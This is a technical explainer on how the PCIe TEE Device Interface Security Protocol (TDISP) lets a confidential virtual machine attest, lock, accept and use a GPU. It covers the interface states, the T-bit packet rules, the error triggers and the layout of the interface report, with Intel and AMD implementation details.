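# TDISP: how a confidential virtual machine verifies and accepts a GPU

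## What problem does TDISP solve, and who takes part?

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is an optional part of PCI Express, the standard that connects a server's processor to graphics processors (GPUs), network cards and other devices. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. TDISP lets a virtual machine in such an environment check a device before relying on it, and then let the device read and write the virtual machine's protected memory directly. *PCI/TSM* (Williams, 2025), a set of Linux kernel patches, describes the protocol as a way to extend a running virtual machine's trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the machine's data to stay protected.

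In the typical case, a customer rents a GPU in someone else's data centre and loads model weights and private prompts onto it, while the operator controls the server.

### What a confidential virtual machine protects

One server usually runs many virtual machines, and a program called the hypervisor divides the memory and devices among them. The hypervisor and the server's own operating system are together called the host. On an ordinary server, the host can read everything inside every virtual machine. The host cannot access the memory of a confidential virtual machine (the guest, from here on), but it still manages the server.

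The processor shuts the host out of the guest's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, describes the usual mechanism. Each guest has its own temporary key, which the host never holds. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts the guest's data when it is written to the memory chips and decrypts it when it is read back. On Intel's servers, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware also detects attempts to corrupt the guest's memory, remap it or replay old contents into it. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Arm and RISC-V processors have their own designs.

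A guest still has to communicate with the outside, so it divides its memory into private memory, which holds its code and sensitive data, and shared memory, which the host can access. AMD (2023) explains in a white paper on its support for TDISP that its processors keep the two apart using a table that records the owner of every page of memory. The processor checks this table on each access, as does the IOMMU, the hardware unit that translates the addresses devices use into real locations in memory.

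### Why a GPU breaks the protection

Hypervisors have long supported device assignment, which connects a whole device, or one function of it, to a single virtual machine. The virtual machine's driver then operates the hardware directly. Memory-mapped input and output (MMIO) lets the driver access the device's registers and memory by reading and writing certain address ranges as if they were ordinary memory. Direct memory access (DMA) lets the device read and write the server's memory without the processor copying the data. A GPU needs both, since its driver sends it commands through MMIO and it fetches much of its data by DMA.

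The host normally sets up both routes. This is harmless if the virtual machine trusts the host, but it is a serious problem for a confidential guest, which does not. The host writes the tables that the IOMMU uses to direct a device's DMA. It also decides what is actually at the addresses that the guest takes to be the GPU's registers. And it controls the device's configuration, including the base address registers, which set where the device appears in the server's address map. In the talk *Exploring I/O Support for Virtualization-Based Trusted Execution Environment*, Intel engineer Wu (2022) adds that nothing protects the physical link between processor and device.

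If a processor opened the guest's private memory to any device the host attached, the host could attach an impostor or a genuine GPU with altered firmware. The host could also redirect the guest's register writes to another device, or change the GPU's configuration just after the guest checked it. Someone with access to the hardware could record or alter the traffic on the link.

The first confidential virtual machines avoided this problem by keeping devices out of their private memory. AMD's processors, for example, treat every access by a device as if it came from the host, so an assigned GPU can reach only shared memory. Data for the device has to pass through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that both the guest and the device can use. The guest encrypts the data and copies it into the buffer, and the device reads it by DMA. Results come back the same way.

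This arrangement is adequate for disks and network cards because they only store or forward data, which software in the guest can encrypt without the device's help. A GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs plaintext in its own memory. As AMD points out, the GPU must therefore take part in any protocol that protects the traffic.

Before TDISP, bringing a GPU inside the guest's protection required a device-specific protocol. NVIDIA built one for its Hopper generation, which Gu and colleagues examined on H100 GPUs. The NVIDIA driver inside the guest opens an encrypted session with a small control processor on the GPU, and the two derive from it the keys that protect data passing through shared memory. This gives the guest a confidential GPU, but each transfer requires extra copying and encryption, and the software must support NVIDIA's own scheme. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper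 GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents TDISP as the other approach. TDISP removes the need for bounce buffers once the guest and GPU have established trust, but the processor and the GPU must both support it, and any switch between them must let encrypted traffic through.

### From separate schemes to a standard

Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, an article for the chip-design company Synopsys, argues that devices need an open framework so that neither the guest nor the host needs special knowledge of each one. Processor makers did not need a common standard for memory encryption, because a hypervisor has to identify the processor it runs on anyway.

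PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCI Express, issued TDISP 1.0 in July 2022, after almost two years of work by Solomon's account. It took the form of an engineering change notice, which is an amendment to a specification already in force. Much of it builds on earlier pieces, and Intel (2023), in its guide for makers of TDISP devices, gives their dates:

- Data Object Exchange (DOE), March 2020: a mailbox in the device through which software passes messages to it.
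- Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA), April 2020: the rules for using SPDM over PCI Express. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, comes from another standards body, DMTF. With it a device proves its identity, reports its firmware and sets up an encrypted session.
- Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), October 2021 for version 1.0.A: encryption and authentication of the packets on the link.

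PCI-SIG wrote the TDISP notice for revisions 5.0 and 6.0 of PCI Express and merged it into revision 6.1, according to the list of specifications that accompanies *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*, a tool for testing whether devices work with Intel's processors. TDISP is chapter 11 of that revision, according to a Linux patch that Helgaas (2024) reviewed in *PCI/TSM*. It is still a chapter of revision 7.0.

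TDISP standardises the exchange between processor and device, and the behaviour each may expect of the other. Systems still differ in other ways, and Williams complains of an "alphabet soup" of mechanisms. Each processor architecture has its own programming interface for the trusted component on its side, and devices have quirks in how they handle TDISP's state changes.

### The parties, and whom the guest trusts

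TDISP has five parties. The standard's name for the guest is TVM, short for TEE virtual machine.

| Party | What it does | On Intel and AMD systems | Does the guest rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | Checks the device and decides whether to accept it | A TDX "trust domain"; an SEV-SNP guest | |
| Host | Allocates hardware, attaches and detaches interfaces, carries messages | The hypervisor and the server's operating system | Never for secrecy or integrity |
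| TEE Security Manager (TSM) | Enforces the rules on the processor side | Intel's TDX module and parts of the processor's PCI Express hardware; the AMD Secure Processor | From the start |
| Device Security Manager (DSM) | Enforces the rules inside the device | The device maker's own hardware and firmware | Only after acceptance |
| Device interface (TDI) | Does the work for the guest | A whole device or one function of it | Only after acceptance |

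The device interface is the unit that the host assigns. Many devices support single-root I/O virtualization, a PCI Express feature that lets one device appear as several. Such a device has a physical function, through which the host manages it, and several virtual functions, which the host can assign to different virtual machines. AMD regards this as the natural way to build a TDISP device, with each virtual function as one device interface. The host's driver then keeps the physical function, and Solomon notes that the standard forbids the physical function from tampering with the protection of the virtual ones. Wu also counts a physical function or an entire device as a possible interface, so a guest can have a whole GPU to itself.

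Processor makers assign the TSM role to different components. AMD uses its Secure Processor, a separate security processor on the same chip. TDX Connect, Intel's extension of TDX to trusted devices, uses the TDX module, the software that already protects TDX guests from the hypervisor. According to the TDX Connect architecture specification (Intel, 2025), once the host enables the feature, only this module can write to certain IOMMU registers and to the link-encryption settings of the processor's PCI Express port. The TSM therefore controls the settings that the host could otherwise abuse, while the host still decides which guest gets which device.

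A guest trusts a component when it depends on that component to behave correctly. Before the guest accepts a device interface, it trusts only the processor and the TSM, and a malicious GPU cannot access its private memory. Accepting an interface adds the device's DSM to the guest's trusted computing base. According to Intel's device guide, this adds the entire DSM even if the guest accepts only one of many interfaces, and on a GPU that can include a good deal of firmware. Two guests that each use one virtual function on the same GPU both depend on its DSM to isolate them from each other. A guest may accept several interfaces, but each interface may belong to at most one guest.

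The host can attach and lock a device, and the TSM can open a session with it, but the device stays outside the guest's trusted computing base until the guest has checked and explicitly accepted it. The guest may delegate certificate checks to a remote service it trusts.

### What the standard sets out to protect

The device guide quotes the standard's objectives for a TDISP device, which concern the guest's data, code and execution state. Nothing outside the guest's trusted computing base should be able to read these (confidentiality) or modify them (integrity). The objectives also cover protection against replay, in which an attacker records a valid packet and sends it again later to the same effect. Inside the device, memory that holds a guest's data must have mechanisms for confidentiality, but integrity protection is optional.

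Attackers in this model include the host, other guests, other devices on the server, and people with physical access to the link. Solomon attributes the concern with the link to cloud computing. Customers now share data centres that they do not own or staff, so an attack with a bus analyser or a tampered switch now seems plausible. Gu and colleagues give a fuller list of attacks for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. An attacker may load different firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one guest to another, or detach and reattach it. They exclude the most elaborate physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside.

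The standard does not require protection against denial of service. The host remains in charge of the hardware, so it can refuse to attach a GPU, discard messages or take the device away in the middle of a computation. In AMD's design, the hypervisor can detach an interface at any time without the guest's cooperation, because the operator may need the GPU back after the guest has crashed. The guest can lose its work, but the device must purge the guest's private data before anyone else can use the interface.

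### How a device comes into use

Setting up a device takes three phases. The TSM first opens an SPDM session with the device, then uses that session to set the keys for the link. These two phases happen once per device. In the third phase, the parties lock, check and start one interface for one guest, and they repeat this phase for each additional interface.

The session begins when the host asks the TSM to connect to the device. On AMD's systems, the device's mailbox lies in a region that the host controls, so the host relays the messages. The TSM composes a request, and the host writes it into the mailbox and brings back the reply, repeating this until the TSM reports that it has finished. Intel's systems work in much the same way. Relaying the messages does not reveal the session keys to the host, because the TSM and the DSM agree on them by a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties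 derive a shared secret even if an observer sees every message. The device also proves that it holds the private key belonging to its certificate, which prevents the host from posing as the device with that certificate. Both ends then encrypt and authenticate their messages with AES-256-GCM, so the host can still drop messages but cannot read them or alter them undetected.

During this phase the TSM also collects the device's certificates and its measurements, which are cryptographic digests of its firmware or configuration. Each guest, not the TSM, later decides whether they are good enough. Intel's guide also lets the device authenticate the host side, but this is optional, and the guide notes that it may be hard to give a software TSM its own certificate and private key.

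The TSM sets up the link keys by sending messages inside the SPDM session. PCI Express has three kinds of traffic: requests that need no answer, requests that need one, and the answers. Each kind has its own key in each direction, for a total of six. The TSM programs each key into the device with a KEY_PROG message and loads the matching keys into the processor's port. It then activates the keys with K_SET_GO, at the receiving ends before the transmitting ones. The device's side of the encrypted stream starts before the processor's, and software holds back the device's own traffic until both sides are running, so neither end receives an encrypted packet before it is ready.

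IDE can encrypt a single hop between neighbouring ports ("link" encryption) or the whole path from the processor's port to the device ("selective" encryption). Intel's architecture uses selective encryption so that switches on the path handle only ciphertext and stay out of the trusted computing base. Even with encryption, a packet that arrives with a valid key could have come from the wrong party, because several interfaces and the host itself may use the same device. Encrypted packets therefore carry a mark called the T bit, which shows that they came from within a trusted environment. Both the processor and the device use it to decide what a packet may reach.

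Once the session and the link are in place, the host picks an interface for a guest, allocates its address ranges and asks the TSM to lock the interface. The TSM sends the device LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST, which moves the interface from the first of its four states to the second. The guest then checks the device's certificates and measurements, along with a report of the interface's configuration. It rejects the device if anything fails its policy. Otherwise, it accepts the address ranges and the DMA mappings, and the TSM sends START_INTERFACE_REQUEST, after which the guest and GPU can reach each other directly. The lock and start messages must travel in the same SPDM session as the link keys, so the same TSM secures the link and controls the interface.

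To end the arrangement, the host instructs the TSM to send STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST, either because the guest requested it or because the host is reclaiming the device. The host then removes the mappings. Once no interface of the device is in use, the host can also close the encrypted stream and the SPDM session.

The interface must be locked before the guest starts its checks. According to AMD, attestation is useless to a guest if someone can change the interface's configuration partway through.

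## What does each interface state allow, and what causes a change of state?

Every device interface is in one of four states: CONFIG_UNLOCKED, CONFIG_LOCKED, RUN or ERROR. The DSM, the trusted component inside the device, tracks each interface separately. One virtual function of a GPU can therefore be running for a guest while the host is still setting up another. An interface can change state in these ways:

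```
CONFIG_UNLOCKED  --LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST-->             CONFIG_LOCKED
CONFIG_LOCKED    --START_INTERFACE_REQUEST-->            RUN
CONFIG_LOCKED, RUN  --fault or forbidden change-->       ERROR
CONFIG_LOCKED, RUN, ERROR  --STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST-->   CONFIG_UNLOCKED
ERROR  --device has erased all the guest's data-->       CONFIG_UNLOCKED
```

### What the device must do in each state

CONFIG_UNLOCKED is the default state, in which the host sets the interface's address ranges and other registers. The device gives no security guarantees in this state, so Intel warns in its architecture specification against placing confidential data in the interface, and the DSM must refuse to start the interface. Some interfaces never leave CONFIG_UNLOCKED. If the host assigns an unlocked interface to an ordinary virtual machine, the interface can send and receive unencrypted traffic like any other PCI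 Express function. According to Intel's device guide, the TSM must then keep the interface unlocked until the host takes it back.

The host requests CONFIG_LOCKED when it has finished the setup. The DSM first verifies that the interface meets TDISP's security requirements. The device also discards any requests and data left over from the unlocked state, so that a DMA transfer the host queued earlier cannot run after the guest's checks. Once the interface is locked, the DSM monitors its security-relevant settings and moves the interface to ERROR if any of them change. The guest cannot use the interface yet, because the interface rejects all access to its protected memory and may not perform DMA.

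In the RUN state, the guest can read and write the GPU's protected registers and memory, and the GPU can use DMA to access the guest's memory. The configuration stays locked while the interface is in this state.

An interface enters ERROR when the DSM detects a forbidden change or a fault. The device must then stop DMA, reject access to protected memory and keep the guest's data from leaking. It may start erasing that data immediately or wait for a stop message.

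### Why there is a locked state between setup and use

In CONFIG_LOCKED, the guest can examine a configuration that no longer changes, before the GPU can access the guest's private memory. If the guest checked an unlocked interface, the host could still change it before the GPU started, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Starting the GPU before checking it might let an unchecked device reach private memory.

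Engineers have disagreed about whether the host must wait for the guest's approval before starting the interface. Kardashevskiy (2023), in *Re: TDISP enablement*, a message to a Linux mailing list, described AMD's plan for a single host command that would lock the interface and start it before the guest had checked it. Samuel Ortiz, working on a similar design for RISC-V processors, objected that RUN means the guest has accepted the interface. DMA from a device in RUN is supposed to succeed, so a processor that blocks it makes an error condition part of normal operation. Kardashevskiy replied that a device does little until a driver tells it where to read and write. AMD's processors also block the device's access to private memory, and the guest's access to the device, until the guest approves both. Kardashevskiy still suspected that an early start could cause harm.

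AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) allows the guest to check an interface before or after it starts. The host assigns an interface to a guest with the command TIO_TDI_BIND, which includes a bit called STATE_TRANSITION. If the host sets the bit to 0, an unlocked interface stops at CONFIG_LOCKED. If the host sets it to 1, the interface passes through CONFIG_LOCKED to RUN before the guest checks it. The later check is still meaningful because the configuration is also frozen in RUN. However, until the guest accepts the running interface, only the processor keeps the GPU out of private memory. In CONFIG_LOCKED, the GPU would also have to refrain from DMA.

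On Intel's systems, the TSM makes sure that the guest's view of the GPU's protected memory is in place before it lets the interface start. Linux is moving towards separate steps for locking and accepting a device on all processors. A patch by Williams that adds guest support to *PCI/TSM* gives the guest an operation for each step. Kardashevskiy's later *PCI/TSM* patches bring the locked and running states to AMD guests.

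### The messages that lock, start and stop an interface

Before the first lock, the TSM queries the device for its TDISP version and capabilities, including the number of address bits it supports. Intel requires at least as many as the host uses, and its own TSM rejects any device with fewer than 52. A device that ignored the upper bits of an address could treat two different addresses as the same one, which an attacker might exploit.

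LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST then freezes the configuration. Among its fields are the number of the encrypted link stream that the interface must use and a set of flags. AMD's firmware accepts four flags from the host and passes them on to the device:

- NO_FW_UPDATE (bit 0) forbids firmware updates while the interface is locked, which matters for how far the guest can rely on an earlier check of the firmware.
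- LOCK_MSIX (bit 2) freezes the MSI-X table, which tells the device where to send its interrupts and what to put in them. It also freezes the accompanying list of pending interrupts.
- BIND_P2P (bit 3) allows direct traffic between two devices, such as two GPUs, without a detour through the processor. AMD requires this flag to be 0.
- ALL_REQUEST_REDIRECT (bit 4) concerns devices that look up memory translations in advance and keep them in a cache. It forces requests that use these translations to go through the processor's PCI Express hardware. AMD requires this flag to be 1.

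The TSM on Intel's first TDX Connect platform does not support a locked MSI-X table, cached translations or direct traffic between devices. Two GPUs can still exchange protected data through the processor, which decrypts each packet from one encrypted stream and re-encrypts it for the other.

If the lock succeeds, the device returns a nonce, a single-use random value, in its LOCK_INTERFACE_RESPONSE. START_INTERFACE_REQUEST must contain the same nonce, which prevents a guest's approval from applying to a configuration the guest never saw. Suppose a guest approves a locked GPU, but the host then has the TSM stop the interface, changes its settings and has the TSM lock it again. The second lock produces a new nonce, so a start request prepared for the first lock no longer works.

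A device replies with a TDISP_ERROR message when it cannot carry out a request. *Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security* (Makhija, 2025) lists a wrong nonce, a version mismatch and an insecure link among the causes. This message is different from the ERROR state, which an interface enters when the DSM detects a problem, without any request from the TSM.

STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST returns the interface to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. The DSM halts the interface, completes or flushes outstanding packets and erases the guest's confidential data. A guest that wants to give up a GPU asks the host to have the stop request sent, and can then query the interface's state to confirm that it has stopped. AMD's command for detaching an interface succeeds even when the device no longer responds, so a broken GPU does not hold the host's resources indefinitely.

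TDISP has no message for returning from RUN to CONFIG_LOCKED. AMD's specification mentions this transition once, in its description of TIO_TDI_BIND, but omits it from the accompanying transition table. Williams's patch gives CONFIG_UNLOCKED and ERROR as the only exits from RUN, so Linux has no operation for withdrawing an acceptance while keeping the lock. Linux also refuses to lock, accept or unlock a device while a driver is attached to it. An accepted device must start with no DMA in progress, and detaching the driver is a crude way to ensure this.

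### Which packets an interface accepts and sends

A device distinguishes the guest's traffic from all other traffic by the T bit and the encrypted stream on which a packet arrives. The stream named in the lock request is the interface's bound stream. PCI Express calls a packet that carries a request or an answer a transaction layer packet, or TLP. Intel's guide uses the term TEE-TLP for one that arrives on the bound stream with the T bit set to 1. All other packets count as untrusted, including plaintext packets, packets on any other encrypted stream, and packets on the bound stream with the T bit set to 0.

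The TSM may let ordinary virtual machines use the same encrypted stream, but their packets carry a T bit of 0.

The device also divides its own memory and registers into two kinds. Protected MMIO can hold the guest's data, and the device must keep it confidential. Unprotected MMIO comes with no such duty. The interface report tells the guest which ranges are which. For an interface assigned to a confidential guest, the rules for memory traffic come down to this:

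```
when a memory request arrives:
    if the target is unprotected MMIO:
        accept it
    else if state == RUN
            and the packet came on the bound stream
            and T == 1
            and the address lies in a range tied to that stream:
        accept it
    else:
        reject it

when the interface wants to perform DMA:
    if state == RUN:
        send the request on the bound stream with T = 1
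    else:
        send nothing
```

Each condition for accessing protected MMIO stops different attackers. The state check blocks everyone before the interface is started and after a fault. The stream check stops other devices with their own encrypted streams and anyone who inserts plaintext packets on the link. The T bit stops the host, which may be able to send encrypted packets to the same GPU but cannot mark them as trusted. To reject a request, the device either returns an "unsupported request" response or drops the packet.

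This test does not identify which guest sent the packet. Several interfaces on one device can share a bound stream, so two guests may send packets with the same stream number and the same T bit. The processor therefore has to control which guest can send trusted packets to each interface. On Intel's systems, the TSM allows only the guest that owns the interface to do so.

The table extends the rules to the other kinds of traffic. It follows Intel's reading of TDISP 1.0.

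| Traffic | CONFIG_UNLOCKED | CONFIG_LOCKED | RUN | ERROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to protected MMIO | No protected MMIO exists yet | Reject | Accept only on the bound stream with T = 1 | Reject |
| Access to unprotected MMIO | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Configuration requests | Accept | Accept, but a security-relevant change forces ERROR | Accept, but a security-relevant change forces ERROR | Accept |
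| DMA | Send only for an ordinary virtual machine, without the T bit | Do not send | Send only on the bound stream with T = 1 | Do not send |
| Ordinary interrupts | Send with T = 0 | Send with T = 0 | Send with T = 0 | Send with T = 0 |
| Trusted interrupts | Not available | Do not send | Send only on the bound stream with T = 1 | Do not send |

Unprotected MMIO is accessible in every state. TDISP 1.0 also has a general rule that an interface must reject requests with the T bit set unless it is in RUN, but Intel treats the more specific rule for unprotected MMIO as overriding it. A guest may use trusted packets to reach unprotected MMIO. The link then protects the data in transit, but the device doesn't have to protect it after it arrives. Intel therefore advises guests to keep secrets out of these ranges and to distrust data they read from them.

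Interrupts are trusted only if the TSM set the LOCK_MSIX flag and the MSI-X table lies in one of the interface's locked address ranges. Otherwise, they carry a T bit of 0 even in the RUN state. Intel's first platform does not support trusted interrupts, so a guest there cannot be sure that an interrupt came from the GPU.

When the guest reads from the GPU, the GPU must return the data in a reply, which PCI Express calls a completion, with the same T bit as the request. When the GPU reads from the server's memory, it may use the completion only if its interface has stayed in RUN since it sent the request. An interface that failed and later started again must therefore reject data it requested before the failure.

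### The T bit does not describe the target

The T bit marks where a packet came from. PCI Express has no bit to show whether the target memory is private or shared, and Intel's guide calls this a known limitation. A GPU in RUN sets the T bit on all its DMA requests, whether they go to private or shared memory.

The processor, rather than the GPU, distinguishes private memory from shared memory. On Intel's systems, a request with the T bit set can reach both, while a request without it can reach only shared memory. Some processors clear the T bit on data that comes from shared memory, so under TDISP a running interface ignores the T bit on the completions it receives and can't use it to tell the two kinds of memory apart.

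Data that the host may have written can arrive at the GPU looking the same as data from the guest's private memory, and a GPU that put both in one cache could not tell them apart later. Intel advises device makers not to cache them together unless each entry records whether it is private or shared. Software in the guest also has to keep track of which buffers the host can change, because the GPU cannot.

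### Why configuration requests can stay unencrypted

Configuration requests read and write a device's standard PCI Express registers, including the base address registers. TDISP does not require encryption or authentication for these requests, and Intel's processors do not send them through the encrypted stream.

The lock makes this safe because the DSM moves the interface to ERROR after any change to a setting the guest relies on, whether the host sent the request or someone on the link forged it. Proving that a request came from the host would not protect the guest, since the host is allowed to send configuration requests.

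Reading the registers is not a problem because the guest does not have to trust the values it sees there. On AMD's systems, for example, host software emulates the guest's view of the configuration registers, so the host could present false values. The guest checks the address ranges against the interface report, which it receives through the SPDM session.

Leaving configuration requests outside the encrypted stream also makes failures easier to repair. If the device detects a corrupted packet and stops accepting anything on the stream, the host can still reach the configuration registers. It can then stop the affected interfaces, disable and re-enable the stream, and restart the interfaces. Link encryption between neighbouring ports encrypts configuration requests as well, so after the same failure the device rejects them too, and the host has to reset it.

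### What forces an interface into ERROR

Manocha (2025), in a set of conference slides, describes ERROR as the state for security breaches. The triggers in Intel's guide are broader and include ordinary hardware faults:

- **Configuration changes.** Someone changes a setting that affects the interface's operation or security. Examples are a base address register for protected memory and the requester ID, the number by which the interface identifies itself when it sends a request.
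- **Loss of link security.** The bound stream leaves its secure state. This happens if a packet fails its authentication check, if the packet counters no longer agree, or if software disables the stream.
- **Loss of the SPDM session.** The session between the TSM and the DSM ends. Some devices expect a regular heartbeat message and end the session after two heartbeat periods without one. The host has to prompt the TSM to send it, so a careless host can bring down a working GPU.
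- **Failed completions.** The interface sends a request and receives a refusal, or no answer at all after retries.
- **Corrupted data.** The interface receives a "poisoned" packet, which is one that carries a warning that its contents are damaged, or the device finds an error in the guest's data that it cannot correct.
- **Resets.** The host resets the interface or the device.
- **Untrusted address translations.** A device that caches memory translations asks for one with the T bit set and receives an answer without it.

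Device makers can add their own triggers. The guide does not require the device to distinguish an attack from a fault, and often it could not, because a packet fails authentication in the same way whether an attacker altered it or a bad connector damaged it.

Some less serious link errors leave a stream in its secure state, and the device continues to operate. This happens when a packet arrives for a stream that does not exist, or when a packet fails an optional checksum on its contents.

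A function-level reset of one virtual function normally affects only that function's interface. If the host resets the physical function that manages the encrypted stream, the stream becomes insecure and the interfaces on all of that physical function's virtual functions enter ERROR, although the SPDM session survives. A link failure has the same effect, because guests sharing a GPU may also share its stream.

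A conventional reset, which restarts the whole device, also ends the SPDM session. Intel's guide is inconsistent about the resulting state. Its text puts every interface in CONFIG_UNLOCKED, while a table of examples puts them in ERROR. In either case, the device must clear the guests' data and all its keys, so the parties have to repeat the setup from the beginning.

The DSM can change an interface's state without being asked, so the TSM's record may be out of date. Intel states that its TSM does not have current information about an interface's state for this reason. The guest or the TSM can request the current state with GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_STATE. The device does not have to report an error, since the host could block the report. However, a guest that reads a register on a failed interface usually gets a value in which every bit is 1. Intel recommends that device makers design their registers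 so that this value is never valid.

AMD's processors can produce the same symptom even when the GPU is working properly. If the GPU's DMA fails because of the host's memory settings, the processor blocks all device traffic to and from that guest. The guest's writes to the GPU then disappear, and its reads return all ones. To lift the block, the host must either shut down the guest or detach every interface the guest uses on the part of the processor's PCI Express hardware that the GPU connects through. Afterwards, the guest can check each device again.

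### Why a failed interface cannot resume

An interface in ERROR can move only to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. Normally the host triggers this by having the TSM send STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST. TDISP also lets a device make the move on its own, but only after erasing all of the guest's confidential data. To return to RUN, the interface must then be locked again, with a new nonce, and started again.

If an interface could return directly from ERROR to RUN, the guest could not rely on its earlier check, because the interface may no longer have the configuration the guest accepted. The device might detect that the old settings were back, but the host may have redirected traffic in the meantime, or the link keys may have been lost. Starting again gives the guest a current configuration to examine.

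Late answers to read requests are another hazard. Each request carries a tag, a short number that the device uses to match the answer to the request. A GPU might request some data, enter ERROR, and start again for a different guest before the answer arrives. If it has already reused the tag for a new request, it could accept the old data as the answer to that request. Intel suggests that the device either avoid reusing the tags of unanswered requests, remain in ERROR until each answer has arrived or timed out, or reset itself.

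### What happens if the host moves the GPU's address range

Suppose a guest will receive a whole GPU as a single interface. The host places the GPU's protected memory at 512 GB in the server's address map, and the TSM locks the interface. While the guest is still checking the report, the host writes a new value to the base address register to move the memory to 768 GB.

1. The write reaches the GPU as an unencrypted configuration request, which the GPU accepts in every state.
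2. The DSM recognises the register as part of the locked configuration and moves the interface to ERROR.
3. The guest finishes its checks and asks for the GPU to start. The interface is no longer in CONFIG_LOCKED, so START_INTERFACE_REQUEST fails.
4. The host has the TSM stop the interface, which returns it to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. The host can now set the address to 768 GB and ask for a new lock.
5. The GPU returns a new nonce and produces a new report. The guest sees the new address range and decides whether to accept it.

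The guest has lost some time but had not yet sent any data to the GPU. The host could move the address range only by letting the guest check the result.

Suppose the guest accepts the GPU at 768 GB, starts it and loads a model's weights. During the computation, the host tries to move the range back to 512 GB. If the GPU continued as before, the guest's next writes to 768 GB might go to whatever device the host had put there.

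1. The DSM detects the change and moves the interface from RUN to ERROR.
2. The GPU stops its DMA and rejects all access to its protected memory, including the guest's own. If it was waiting for data from the guest's memory, it must reject the answer when it arrives.
3. The change may also make the link stream insecure, because the rules for link encryption treat an altered base address register as a possible threat to the stream. On a GPU with several interfaces, this would stop every interface that shares the stream.
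4. The guest reads a register, receives all ones and queries the interface's state. The answer confirms the error.
5. The weights may still be in the GPU's memory, but the host cannot read them there. The GPU has to erase them before it returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, whether it does so on its own or after a stop message.

The host gets back an empty GPU that it can assign again. The guest loses the computation and any results it had not copied out, and it must check and accept the GPU again before it can reload the weights.

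## What does the interface report tell the guest?

By the time a GPU is locked, the guest already has information about its layout, but nearly all of it came from the host. The host can fake the values the guest reads from the base address registers, and it also sets up the mappings behind the guest's addresses. Because the host can make a false register value agree with a false mapping, the guest can't verify either by comparing them.

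According to Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM* patches, the interface report lists the interface's MMIO resources and the properties they will have once the interface enters RUN. The TSM requests the report with GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT, and the device's DSM returns it inside the SPDM session, where the host cannot alter it. Because the interface is locked, the report stays accurate while the guest reads it.

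On AMD's systems, the host delivers the report from the TSM to the guest, along with the device's certificates and measurements. The guest then asks the Secure Processor for a 384-bit digest of the report the processor received, and compares it with a digest of the host's copy. *coco/TSM* (Kumar K.V, 2026), a series of Linux patches for Arm guests, takes the same approach. Intel's TSM passes the range information directly to the guest.

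### The layout and the general settings

The report consists of a fixed header, a list of address ranges and a vendor-specific footer. The *PCI/TSM* patches take this layout from revision 7.0 of PCI Express:

```
header (16 bytes)
    INTERFACE_INFO              2 bytes
    reserved                    2 bytes
    MSI_X_MESSAGE_CONTROL       2 bytes
    LNR_CONTROL                 2 bytes
    TPH_CONTROL                 4 bytes
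    MMIO_RANGE_COUNT            4 bytes

one entry per MMIO range (16 bytes each)
    first page                  8 bytes
    number of pages             4 bytes
    attributes                  4 bytes

footer
    DEVICE_SPECIFIC_INFO_LEN    4 bytes
    DEVICE_SPECIFIC_INFO        length given by the previous field
```

The header describes how the interface behaves as a whole. Intel's TSM checks part of it before the guest does, and Intel's device guide lists the values that its first TDX Connect platform requires:

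| Field | Meaning | Intel's TSM |
|---|---|---|
| INTERFACE_INFO, bit 0 | The device does not allow firmware updates in CONFIG_LOCKED or RUN | Ignores it |
| INTERFACE_INFO, bit 1 | The interface sends DMA requests without a PASID, a number that identifies one process's address space | Must be 1 |
| INTERFACE_INFO, bit 2 | The interface sends DMA requests with a PASID | Must be 0 |
| INTERFACE_INFO, bit 3 | The interface can request address translations and cache them (ATS) | Must be 0 |
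| INTERFACE_INFO, bit 4 | The interface can ask for memory pages that are not currently present (PRS) | Must be 0 |
| MSI_X_MESSAGE_CONTROL | Settings for MSI-X interrupts | Must be 0 |
| LNR_CONTROL | Settings for "lightweight notification", which PCI Express 6.0 dropped | Must be 0 |
| TPH_CONTROL | Settings for processing hints that a device can attach to its packets | Must be 0 |

These requirements mostly reflect which optional features the platform supports. A report that meets them shows that the interface is compatible with the platform, not that it is safe to use.

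The firmware-update bit matters more for security, and Intel leaves it to the guest's policy. On AMD's systems, the guest can also check it in the message that returns the digests, which includes the flags that applied when the interface was locked, such as NO_FW_UPDATE and LOCK_MSIX.

### The list of address ranges

Each entry in the list describes a run of consecutive pages of 4 KiB. It gives the first page, the number of pages and a 32-bit attribute field:

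| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The range contains the MSI-X table |
| 1 | The range contains the list of pending interrupts |
| 2 | IS_NON_TEE_MEM: the range is unprotected |
| 3 | Software may change the range's memory attribute |
| 4–15 | Reserved |
| 16–31 | Range ID |

In the Linux code for Arm guests, the range ID is the number of the base address register that the range belongs to. Several ranges can have the same ID because one register can cover both protected and unprotected pages.

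The IS_NON_TEE_MEM attribute bit distinguishes protected from unprotected MMIO. On AMD's systems, if the bit is 0, a range can appear only in the guest's private address space, but if it is 1, the range can also appear in shared space. AMD therefore suggests that a guest confirm the bit is 0 for any sensitive range. For a GPU, that would include a range through which the driver writes model weights.

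An unprotected range alone is not a sign of tampering. Kardashevskiy notes in the *PCI/TSM* patches for AMD guests that one of his test devices uses no private MMIO for its main function. Whether the attribute is acceptable depends on what the guest will put in the range.

If bit 3 is set, a guest on an AMD system can ask to change the MMIO attribute. The Secure Processor sends the device a SET_MMIO_ATTRIBUTE_REQUEST, and the guest can then read the attribute back. Support for this message is optional in TDISP, and Intel's first TSM does not use it.

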